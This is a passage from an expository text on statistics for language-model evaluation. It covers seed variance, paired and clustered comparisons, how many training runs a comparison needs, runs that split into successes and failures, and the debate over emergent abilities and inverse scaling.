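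On a test this short, question sampling error can be even larger than seed noise. A small DeepSeek model averaged 28.7 percent on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. By the formula for total variance, one run's score has a standard error of about 8.3 points, so the questions contribute √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, would cut the seed noise to 1.5 points but would not reduce the error from the questions.

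Pairing two models' results on the same questions reduces this remaining error, but a published difference can still disappear when the test is run properly. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the DeepSeek model on several tests. In the replication, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent on AIME'24, none significantly better than the DeepSeek model. One model's score on this test also varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. A reversal on a test this small could therefore come from running the two models on different machines.

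### Questions that come in groups

McNemar's test treats each discordant question as an independent coin toss. That assumption is wrong when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage or one problem in several languages. If all five discordant questions in a 5-to-0 result concerned the same circuit diagram, and the larger model had misread it, the result would be closer to one toss than to five.

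The remedy is a clustered standard error. For each question, let *d_i* be the small model's score minus the large model's, and let *d̄* be the average of these differences. The researcher adds up d_i − d̄ within each group, squares each group's total, and adds the squares:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (group total)²).

If the differences within a group tend to go the same way, the group totals are large, which increases the standard error. If the differences are unrelated, the standard error is about the same as without grouping.

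Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. With groups of equal size *m*, the ratio is roughly √(1 + (m − 1)r), where *r* is the correlation between scores in the same group. For MGSM, where *m* is 10, this implies an *r* of about 0.28. These ratios apply to single scores. The ratio for a gap between two models can differ, because pairing already removes some of the difficulty that questions in a group share.

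Another option is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new sets of questions at random from the existing ones. If the questions are grouped, it has to draw whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all the wordings of a question together in this way for tests that ask one question in several wordings. Tests that a program generates from a few templates need the same treatment, since a thousand variations on one sentence may reveal little more than a handful would. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can do both paired and clustered comparisons.

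### More than two models

A claim about scale usually involves more than two sizes. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired test by writing each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the question + remainder.

A repeated-measures analysis of variance removes the differences in difficulty between questions, then compares the variation between the models' averages with the variation that remains. It gives one p-value for the hypothesis that all the models are equally good. With two models, it is equivalent to the paired test. If the questions are grouped, the formula has another term for the group.

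In a trial with six models of similar size on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, accuracy ranged from 23.8 to 29.1 percent. The overall p-value was 0.0005, compared with 0.013 without matching scores by question. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly when tested one at a time, and three still did after a correction for the number of pairs. Mandujano Reyes also found that including a term for the subject but not for the individual question loses most of the benefit of pairing.

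The overall test can show that some of the models differ, but not that performance falls with size. With four sizes, a researcher can test for a decline by multiplying each question's scores by 3, 1, −1 and −3, from the smallest model to the largest, and adding the results. A positive average of these sums across questions indicates a downward trend. The researcher can calculate the average's standard error from the spread of the sums, with clustering if necessary.

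All these methods treat the trained models as fixed. Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed had no effect on accuracy, about 5 percent of pairs would have had a p-value below 0.05. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, more pairs did than chance would explain, while on HellaSwag fewer did. A significant result is therefore evidence about only the two models tested, and a second training run at each size might not repeat it.

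## Measuring how much scores vary between training runs

The direct way to measure seed variance is to train the same model several times with different seeds and take the standard deviation of the scores, written *s* below. Any gap in scores between two model sizes then has to be judged against *s*.

Few researchers can afford to train a large model several times with different seeds. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeats from independent seeds are uncommon, and cites two recent comparisons, on models with 1 to 8 billion weights, that used one run per method. Most people who want to know *s* therefore rely on models that someone else trained.

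### The available suites

The 25 BERT models in MultiBERTs, from Sellam and colleagues, are all the same size. PolyPythias, from van der Wal and colleagues, has ten runs at each of five sizes and about 7,000 new checkpoints. In both suites, the seed changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights, changing only the starting weights. They did not release the models, so nobody else can test them on new tasks.

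Newer suites cover more sizes but have fewer runs at each. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 text datasets. Delphi, from the open Marin project, includes larger models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) used three Delphi runs at each of 11 sizes.

| Suite | Sizes | Runs per size | Training text per run |
|---|---|---|---|
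| MultiBERTs | BERT-base only | 25 | Same for all |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion only | 10 | 210 billion tokens |
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 | 300 billion tokens |
| DataDecide | 14 sizes, 4 million to 1 billion | 3 per collection | Up to 100 billion tokens, more for larger models |
| Delphi | 11 sizes, 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 | 1.2 to 160 billion tokens, more for larger models |

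PolyPythias is the best of these for claims about size alone, because all its models trained on the same amount of text. But every size scored at chance on several harder tests, including ARC Challenge, so those tests can't show ability falling from one size to the next. In DataDecide and Delphi, training compute changes along with size, so a fall across sizes can't be attributed to size alone. Some DataDecide runs also stop early. According to *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), the last released checkpoints of the 750-million-parameter models are about 41 percent of the way through their planned training. The description page for one Delphi model, Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, warns that accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations of training compute, even while the probabilities of the right answers improve. The smaller Delphi models therefore suit claims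 about probabilities better than claims about accuracy.

Anyone who trains new runs should check what the seed changes. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed never reached the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the same examples in the same order. The paper therefore calls its standard deviations a lower bound.

The figures from Madaan and colleagues may be only slightly too low. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training five models of 300 million weights in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources were independent and their effects simply added, varying both would have given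 √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but the result suggests that either source alone produces most of the spread. It also fits the earlier finding that a seed's effect on the score depends on the combination of weights and order.

### How large the spread is

The table gives Madaan and colleagues' standard deviations in percentage points, averaged over 21 checkpoints. COPA tests whether a model can choose the more plausible cause or effect. The last column gives the question sampling error, which is the half-width of their 95 percent confidence intervals divided by 1.96.

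| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On the first four tests, the seeds matter less than the choice of questions. This is because all ten models answered the same questions, so a hard test lowers all their scores together. Only questions that some runs get right and others get wrong add to the spread. Let *r_i* be the share of runs that answer question *i* correctly. If luck on one question is unrelated to luck on another, the variance of the score between runs is

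s² = (1/n²) × (sum over questions of r_i(1 − r_i)).

Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions every run gets the same 500 right and the same 300 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 200. The runs then average 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs. The standard error from sampling the questions is 1.5 points.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, checked this formula by training a small image classifier 60,000 times. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual value was 0.149. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other, so the "good" seeds had mostly been lucky with particular images. With much shorter training, the formula predicted 0.22 points but the actual value was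 0.56, which implies real differences in quality of about √(0.56² − 0.22²), or 0.5 points.

Language models don't always behave like Jordan's fully trained classifiers. Madaan and colleagues describe the seed variance as generally well below the confidence interval, but they are comparing one standard deviation across seeds with nearly two standard errors. The standard deviation is larger than one standard error on five of their 14 tests, by over 50 percent on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, and by a small amount on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Independent luck on each question can't produce a spread that large, so some runs must have done better or worse on many questions at once.

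A higher score does not necessarily reflect more knowledge. On MMLU the models had to pick a letter and averaged 25.9 percent, barely above chance, so the runs may have differed mainly in which letter they chose most often. When the software instead compared the probabilities of the full answers, average accuracy rose to 37.5 percent and the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points.

The value of *s* on one test is a poor estimate of its value on another. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with eight seeds. HellaSwag scores were again relatively stable, but accuracy on other tests varied greatly. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained its baseline model three times. The model's average score stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 percent, but its score on BLiMP, a grammar test, varied by 1.6 points.

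### Similar scores, different answers

Two runs can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where *a* is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and *c* is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In PolyPythias it settled at about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, this means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. A pattern in individual answers therefore needs checking on more than one run, even if the average score is stable.

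Agreement was higher, at about 0.7, after only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the barely trained models all started with the same wrong default answer, in which case high agreement is not a sign of ability.

They also looked for failed runs, using the final scores on four tests where the models beat chance. They counted a run as an outlier if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both had 410 million weights, and they were the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error. A researcher whose only run was one of these two would have underestimated how well models of that size usually score.

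This rule doesn't work for small sets of runs, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to detect it. Among *k* runs, no score can be more than (k − 1)/√k standard deviations from the average. For five runs, that limit is about 1.8, so the rule can never flag any of them.

Training loss is a better basis for excluding runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues dropped a PolyPythias run if its loss on recent text was clearly above the median for its size, which removed eight of the 50. Excluding runs this way also reduces the measured spread. A study that does so should therefore apply one rule to every size, choose it before seeing the task scores, and report results with and without the exclusions. If the scores fall into separate groups of successes and failures, the standard deviation is a poor summary whether or not runs are excluded.

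### How many runs a comparison needs

If two model sizes have the same standard deviation *s* across seeds, the gap between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. If only seed noise separates the two runs, the gap will be below 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or about 2.8 times *s*, in 95 percent of comparisons. On ARC Challenge, a gap under about 2.2 points between two single runs is within the range expected from seed noise.

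With *k* runs at each size, the standard error of the gap between the averages is s√(2/k). For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall of δ points with a two-sided threshold of 0.05, the number of runs at each size is

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ², or about 15.7 × s² / δ².

For a 1-point fall at s = 0.8, this gives about 10 runs per size. A fall half as large needs four times as many runs.

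| Test | Largest unremarkable gap between two single runs | Runs per size to detect a 1-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.6 points | 1 |
| MMLU | 1.6 points | 5 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 points | 10 |
| HumanEval | 3.1 points | 19 |
| COPA | 6.0 points | 73 |

These numbers treat *s* as known. The single run for HellaSwag is enough only if someone has already measured the spread for similar models, since one run reveals nothing about it. Even several runs give a rough estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the true value is a fixed multiple of the estimate:

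| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 times the estimate | 6.3 times |
| 5 | 0.6 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 25 | 0.8 times | 1.4 times |

A standard deviation of 0.8 points estimated from ten runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.55 to 1.46 points. Detecting a 1-point fall could therefore take as few as 5 runs per model size or as many as 34.

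A researcher who estimates *s* from the same runs being compared should also replace 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution. That number is 2.10 with ten runs at each of two sizes and 2.78 with three runs at each. For the ARC Challenge example, this raises the requirement from 10 runs per size to 11 or 12.

Pooling groups of runs gives a more precise estimate of the spread if the spread is similar across the groups. The researcher squares the standard deviation of each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. Pooling three runs at each of five sizes gives about as precise an estimate as eleven runs at one size. DataDecide has three runs on each of 25 collections of text, so pooling across the collections would narrow the interval at each size to between 0.84 and 1.24 times the estimate.

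The calculation so far covers only the questions in the test. If the claim extends to other questions of the same kind, the standard error of the gap becomes

SE = √(2s²/k + v/n),

where *v* is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two sizes' average scores. This slightly overstates the error, because some of the randomness between runs enters both terms. But it shows why extra training runs can't make up for a short test.

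Sellam and colleagues handle both sources of chance with the Multi-Bootstrap, a version of the bootstrap that redraws the training runs as well as the questions. In one example they compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 runs of each and a test covering 60 occupations. Redrawing only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005, but this ignored the chance involved in which occupations were tested. Redrawing only the occupations gave 0.053, and redrawing both gave 0.132. The method needs a reasonable number of runs, because redrawing only three understates the standard deviation between seeds by almost a fifth.

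Changing the metric can reduce the number of runs needed. Madaan and colleagues recommend scores based on probabilities because their average on HumanEval was 124 times the standard deviation, compared with 7 times for the share of problems solved. But this ratio can be high even when a test measures nothing. It was 52 for MMLU accuracy, although the models were close to guessing. For a reversal, the useful ratio is the difference in average score between the model sizes, divided by *s*.

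### Why equal seed numbers are not pairs

PolyPythias has a run with seed 3 at every size, but sharing that seed does not make the 14-million and 410-million-parameter models a matched pair. A seed only sets the starting point of a random number generator, and because the two models have different numbers of weights, the same seed gives them unrelated starting values. They may share a data order, but in the experiment with ninety recombined seeds described earlier, a data order that was good for one set of starting weights was not reliably good for another.

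Sellam and colleagues therefore treat models with different architectures as unpaired and assume that the random variation in their scores is uncorrelated. This is cautious unless runs that score unusually well at one size tend to go with runs that score unusually badly at the other, which there is little reason to expect.

Two models form a real pair when both come from the same pretrained model. Sellam and colleagues further trained each of their 25 BERT models on text with swapped gender pronouns. The bias score, a correlation, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. The ranges overlap, but most individual models improved, and a paired test gave a p-value of 0.001.

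Unpaired runs also allow an exact test that doesn't require an estimate of *s*. If size makes no difference, every way of dividing the scores between the two sizes is equally likely. The probability that all *k* small models beat all *k* large ones is then 1/20 for three runs per size, 1/70 for four and 1/252 for five. With the three runs per size in DataDecide or Delphi, the test can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

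### Seeds in fine-tuning

Scores can vary by several points between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. After comparing several sets of training data, they repeated one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

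They describe the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error, apparently by comparing the 7.7-point range with a margin of ±3.4 points. If that margin is a 95 percent interval, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. Three runs are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. The 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, though even its lower end exceeds the standard error.

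The low score partly reflects how the model presented its answers. The weak run left out the requested final answer line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others. Other behaviour hardly changed. All three runs reasoned in Greek, with typical lengths of 132 to 152 words. A study should estimate *s* separately for each measure it reports, because changing the seed can affect one measure a lot and another very little.

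Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration for a 90 percent chance of detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either. The one accuracy difference they still trust, 6.9 points between two training methods, comes from 15 separately trained models.

The spread is often smaller than this. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and most of the standard deviations over three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, though one reached 6.9 on programming. A claim that a larger model gets worse after fine-tuning should be based on repeated fine-tuning runs at both sizes. A claim about size in general also needs repeated pretraining runs.

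### When only one large run is affordable

One option is to limit the claim to the particular large model, which requires only the paired tests on questions. To say something about size, a researcher can train the smaller model several times and see whether the single large score lies outside the range that those runs would lead one to expect. For one new run, that range extends

t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

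on either side of the average of the *k* small runs, where *t* is 2.26 for ten runs. If the small runs average 60 percent and have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the range is 58.1 to 61.9. A large model that scores 55 percent is far outside it.

The large model's seed variance is unknown, which is a weakness, but one can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the gap. Here, a 5-point difference would be unremarkable only if the large model's scores had a standard deviation of at least 2.5 points, over three times that of the small model.

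The evidence mostly suggests that spread does not grow with model size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much runs from different seeds disagree in predicting the next token, and found that a tenfold increase in size reduced this disagreement by 27 to 37 percent in PolyPythias, DataDecide and Delphi. The measure behaves like a variance, so the equivalent standard deviation falls by about 15 to 21 percent. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

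By this evidence, a standard deviation taken from a smaller model should usually be a little too large, which is the safer error. But runs can agree about the next token and still score differently on a task. Both outliers in PolyPythias were also at its largest size, so small runs can miss failures that appear only in bigger models.

Methods that use less compute than a full second run tend to understate how much scores vary between runs. One is to copy a partly trained model and finish training each copy with a different data order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that copies made later in training differ less from each other. Measuring how much a score changes between neighbouring checkpoints takes even less compute, but those checkpoints also come from a single run.

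The money for a second large run may be better spent on training models at more intermediate sizes, once each and with different seeds. One unlucky run can't produce a steady decline across eight sizes, and by the earlier calculation, such a decline would occur by chance in only one of every 40,320 tasks.

Another option is to repeat only the comparison the conclusion depends on. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* tested whether a short phase of training on artificial text helps a model, using one run for most configurations and three for a key one. The average score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in the three runs, so two extra seeds were enough to show that the gain was stable. On BLiMP, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

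## When training runs split into successes and failures

The formulas in the previous section work best when the scores of repeated runs cluster around their average. On some tasks the scores form two groups instead, because runs that differ only in their seed can either learn a skill or fail to learn it. The average may then be a score that no model gets, and a small change in how often training succeeds can look like a capability reversal.

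Suppose that half the runs at a small model size succeed, and that successful runs score 80 percent. At a larger size only 40 percent succeed, but those runs score 90 percent. Failed runs score 5 percent at both sizes. If *p* is the success rate,

average = p × (score of successes) + (1 − p) × (score of failures).

The average falls from 42.5 percent at the small size to 39 percent at the large one, even though the successful runs improved. With an unchanged success rate, the average would have risen by 5 points, but the lower success rate reduced it by 8.5 points.

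A researcher who trains one model of each size will see one of four outcomes:

| Small model | Large model | Probability | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds (80%) | Fails (5%) | 30% | Falls by 75 points |
| Fails (5%) | Succeeds (90%) | 20% | Rises by 85 points |
| Succeeds (80%) | Succeeds (90%) | 20% | Rises by 10 points |
| Fails (5%) | Fails (5%) | 30% | No change |

So a single pair of runs shows a large reversal 30 percent of the time, and none of the four possible outcomes equals the true difference in averages, a fall of 3.5 points.

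Adding a few more runs doesn't solve the problem. Three runs at the large size all succeed or all fail 28 percent of the time (0.4³ + 0.6³), and their standard deviation is then close to zero. In 2.7 percent of studies with three runs per size, all the small models succeed and all the large ones fail, and the 75-point gap would look like overwhelming evidence in a test that assumes bell-shaped noise. The true standard deviations are about 37 points for the small models and 42 for the large ones. Detecting the 3.5-point fall in the average would take about 2,000 runs per size, and detecting the fall in the success rate would take nearly 400.

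Whether the larger size is worse also depends on how many models someone trains. With one run, the smaller size has the higher expected score. But someone who trains three models and keeps the best can expect a score of 71.6 percent at the larger size and 70.6 percent at the smaller one.

### Counting and addition with hundreds of seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found splits like this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from hundreds of seeds. In their counting task, a model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. For addition, they were trained with up to 35 digits and tested with 40. The team did 250 runs at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. They separately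 varied depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of attention heads per layer, which pick out relevant earlier text).

At many sizes, the runs split into a high group and a low group by accuracy on the longer problems. Following one seed number across sizes could therefore show either a sudden jump or steady improvement on the same task. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy mostly rose gradually. The high group first appeared at three layers or two heads, when most runs at those sizes still failed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the model size needed to learn the task.

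The counting task also showed inverse scaling. As four-layer models got wider, their average accuracy fell over a range of widths and then recovered. Among runs that scored at least 50 percent, however, the average kept rising. The overall average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

The wider models in this range were less likely to learn the task, so Zhao and colleagues go a little too far in calling such U-shaped averages an artifact of the success probability. But width may not be the only cause. All the counting models used the same learning rate, which controls how much training changes the weights at each step, and a rate that works for a narrow model may not work for a wide one.

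Training settings can matter a great deal in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried randomly chosen settings on models of several sizes and measured the share that came close to the best result. That share rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million weights to 28.1 percent at 134 million. A success rate therefore depends on both the model's size and its training settings.

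The average among successful runs can also mislead, because the set of successful runs changes. Suppose a study has ten runs per size and counts any score above 20 percent as a success. At the small size, four runs score 90 percent, one scores 40 and five score 5. At the large size, four score 90 and six score 5. The success rates are 50 and 40 percent and the averages among successes are 80 and 90 percent, as in the first example. The average rises only because the large size has no run scoring 40, since the other successful runs score 90 at both sizes.

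### Language models with some layers reset

To avoid training a full-sized language model from scratch 80 times, Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 models and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the whole models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture.

When MMLU made up 5 percent of the training data, most of the models with 0.5 billion weights scored near zero on it. At 10 percent, they split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25 percent or above. Above 20 percent, all of them scored around 25 percent or higher.

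Guessing among four options scores about 25 percent on average, so a score near zero means a model usually failed to give a valid answer. The two groups differ mainly in whether the models learned to answer in the required form, although some in the upper group also recovered some knowledge. This is a real difference between runs, but it is weak evidence that knowledge or reasoning appears all at once.

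With 10 percent MMLU data, the 1.5-billion-parameter models did not split into successes and failures, and all scored around chance or better. Size may not be the only reason, since these models trained on the data five times and the smaller ones only twice. The larger models did split when the share of MMLU data was lower.

In another experiment, the team trained small models from scratch on artificial English sentences. The models had to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training questions also fitted a simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, which gives wrong answers on the test. In one set-up, three-layer models scored around 70 percent, while most six-layer models scored 100 percent and some scored zero. Someone who trained one model of each size and happened to get a six-layer model that scored zero would have reported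 a drop from about 70 percent to zero. The models that scored zero had consistently learned the wrong rule, so their score would not show a general inability to form questions.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems at every size below 13 billion weights, and then its score jumped. Each size is a separately trained model, so a jump between two sizes could also come from luck in the two training runs.

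Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer has *L* tokens, the probability that the whole answer is right is roughly

p^L.

As *p*, the chance of getting each token right, rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range. Short tests make the jump in accuracy look even sharper. At *p* = 0.3, accuracy is about 0.24 percent, so a model will usually get none of 100 questions right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models more arithmetic problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

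They also found that over 92 percent of the abilities listed as emergent on BIG-Bench were scored with one of two all-or-nothing metrics. The evidence would be stronger if they had compared this figure with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those metrics. They do not claim that emergent abilities never occur.

The same formula applies to declines. If *p* falls from 0.98 to 0.90, accuracy on five-token answers falls from 90 to 59 percent. If all questions are equally hard, this metric can exaggerate a decline but can't create one. If difficulty varies, the share of correct tokens and the share of fully correct answers can move in opposite directions. Suppose *p* rises from 0.9 to 1 on half the questions and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on the rest. The share of correct tokens falls from 70 to 65 percent, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 31 to 50 percent.

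Jason Wei, first author on both the emergence paper and the study of U-shaped scaling on the Prize tasks, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei argues that people often need the exact answer, and that giving partial credit for answering 37 to "15 + 23" does little to show whether a model can add. Wei also had not seen substantial evidence that smoother metrics could predict when exact accuracy would jump. On one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the loss changed abruptly.

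Wei's other examples include U-shaped curves. But with one run per size, we can't tell whether such a curve reflects a change in ability or a change in the fraction of training runs that succeed.

Zhao and colleagues' results support a position between the two. Each model either learns the skill or doesn't, so the jumps are real, but increasing model size changes the probability of success rather than pushing the model past a fixed threshold. To check that the metric had not created the groups, the team repeated the analysis with continuous measures. For addition and counting, they used the highest loss on any single token in each answer. The addition runs still formed two groups, but the failed counting runs were more spread out, so the evidence is weaker for counting, the task that showed inverse scaling.

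For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models with 10 percent MMLU data, the loss on MMLU answers also formed separate groups (dip test, p < 0.001). The loss on the training text was distributed around a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so ordinary variation in how well the models learned to predict text is unlikely to explain the groups.

### How the dip test works

The dip test checks whether a set of scores has more than one peak. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, define the dip in three steps:

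1. For every possible score, calculate the share of runs at or below it. Plotted, these shares form a staircase from 0 to 1.
2. Among all distributions with a single peak, find the one whose curve stays closest to the staircase.
3. Measure the largest vertical gap that remains between the two. This is the dip.

The p-value is the probability of a dip at least this large in a sample of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely. In large samples, the uniform distribution is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell apart from one with several peaks.

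For two tight groups, the dip is about half the share of runs in the smaller group. An even split gives 0.25, and a 40/60 split gives 0.20. Rare failures are hard to detect this way, because one failure in ten runs gives a dip of about 0.05, and any ten different scores give at least that much. With three different scores the dip is always 1/6, so the test is uninformative for a study with three runs per size. A low p-value isn't enough to conclude that the groups are successes and failures. Confirming that requires looking at what the models in each group do.

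### Evidence from full pretraining

The Qwen experiments may exaggerate how often runs split, because the models had only a small amount of data from which to relearn what the reset layers had done. Full pretraining gives a model far more opportunity to learn.

The closest test on fully pretrained models is in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used the ten PolyPythias runs at each of five sizes. One task was to complete a repeated string of text. Some of the smaller runs never learned it, but all ten did at 160 million weights and at 410 million. A harder task was to read a sentence in which John gives something away and name Mary as the recipient. Most runs at about 124 million weights could not do this.

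The team counted a run as successful if its most probable next token on a single prompt was correct. This rule sorts any set of runs into two groups, so the sorting is not evidence of a split. Better evidence comes from individual runs, in which the probability of the correct token stayed low for a long time and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Copying a few attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it produced much of the improvement. This suggests that the jump came from a specific mechanism the runs had acquired, rather than from the metric.

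Testing with a single prompt can also make success look more reliable than it is. All ten of the largest runs solved the original repetition prompt, but only seven of them appear in a follow-up analysis limited to runs that solved several such prompts.

Success became more common with size on these tasks, so larger models did better on average. A single pair of runs can still show the opposite. If 70 percent of small runs and 90 percent of large ones learn a skill, then in 7 percent of pairs the small model will have it and the large one won't. A search through 100 such skills would find seven false reversals on average.

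Standard benchmarks show little sign of splitting. As described earlier, van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among the same 50 runs. Runs can split on individual skills without splitting on a benchmark, because a benchmark averages over many skills. If a score depended equally on 1,000 skills, and each run had an independent 50 percent chance of learning each one, the scores would have a single peak and a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. Splits are therefore more of a risk for claims about narrow tasks.

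There is little evidence from larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the three baseline runs with 3 billion weights had almost equal average scores. But at 95 percent confidence, three successes in three runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent, and ten successes in ten runs with a rate as high as 26 percent.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pretrained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on each of 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. MMLU scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose, and the rise also appeared on continuous metrics. If loss fully determined performance, two runs with equal loss could not differ in whether they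 had learned a skill. The study does not rule out such differences, because its models varied in size and amount of training text, and it did not compare seeds. It also used broad benchmarks, where differences in individual skills could cancel out.

No one knows how much of the irregularity in published scaling curves comes from splits between successful and failed runs. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that such curves often change direction, show no trend or rise suddenly. Most scaling studies train one model per size, so their data can't show how much splits contribute.

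Sometimes the whole training run fails. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight models trained on web text from different seeds. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (lower means better text prediction), while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Checking the training loss can catch failures like these, but would probably miss a run that predicts text normally and lacks one particular skill.

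### What to report

A study should report the score of every run, including those excluded from the analysis, preferably as points on a plot. *Through the Looking Glass* does this for its three failed runs, which it excluded based on quality alone, before calculating the measures of interest.

A standard deviation is a poor substitute for the individual scores. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), a study of small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, gives a standard deviation of 48.7 across three runs of one method. One run scored 0.9 percent. If the other two were about equal, they must have scored around 85 percent. Those three scores describe the method much better than the standard deviation does. The paper reports all its runs and warns that three are too few to estimate the spread.

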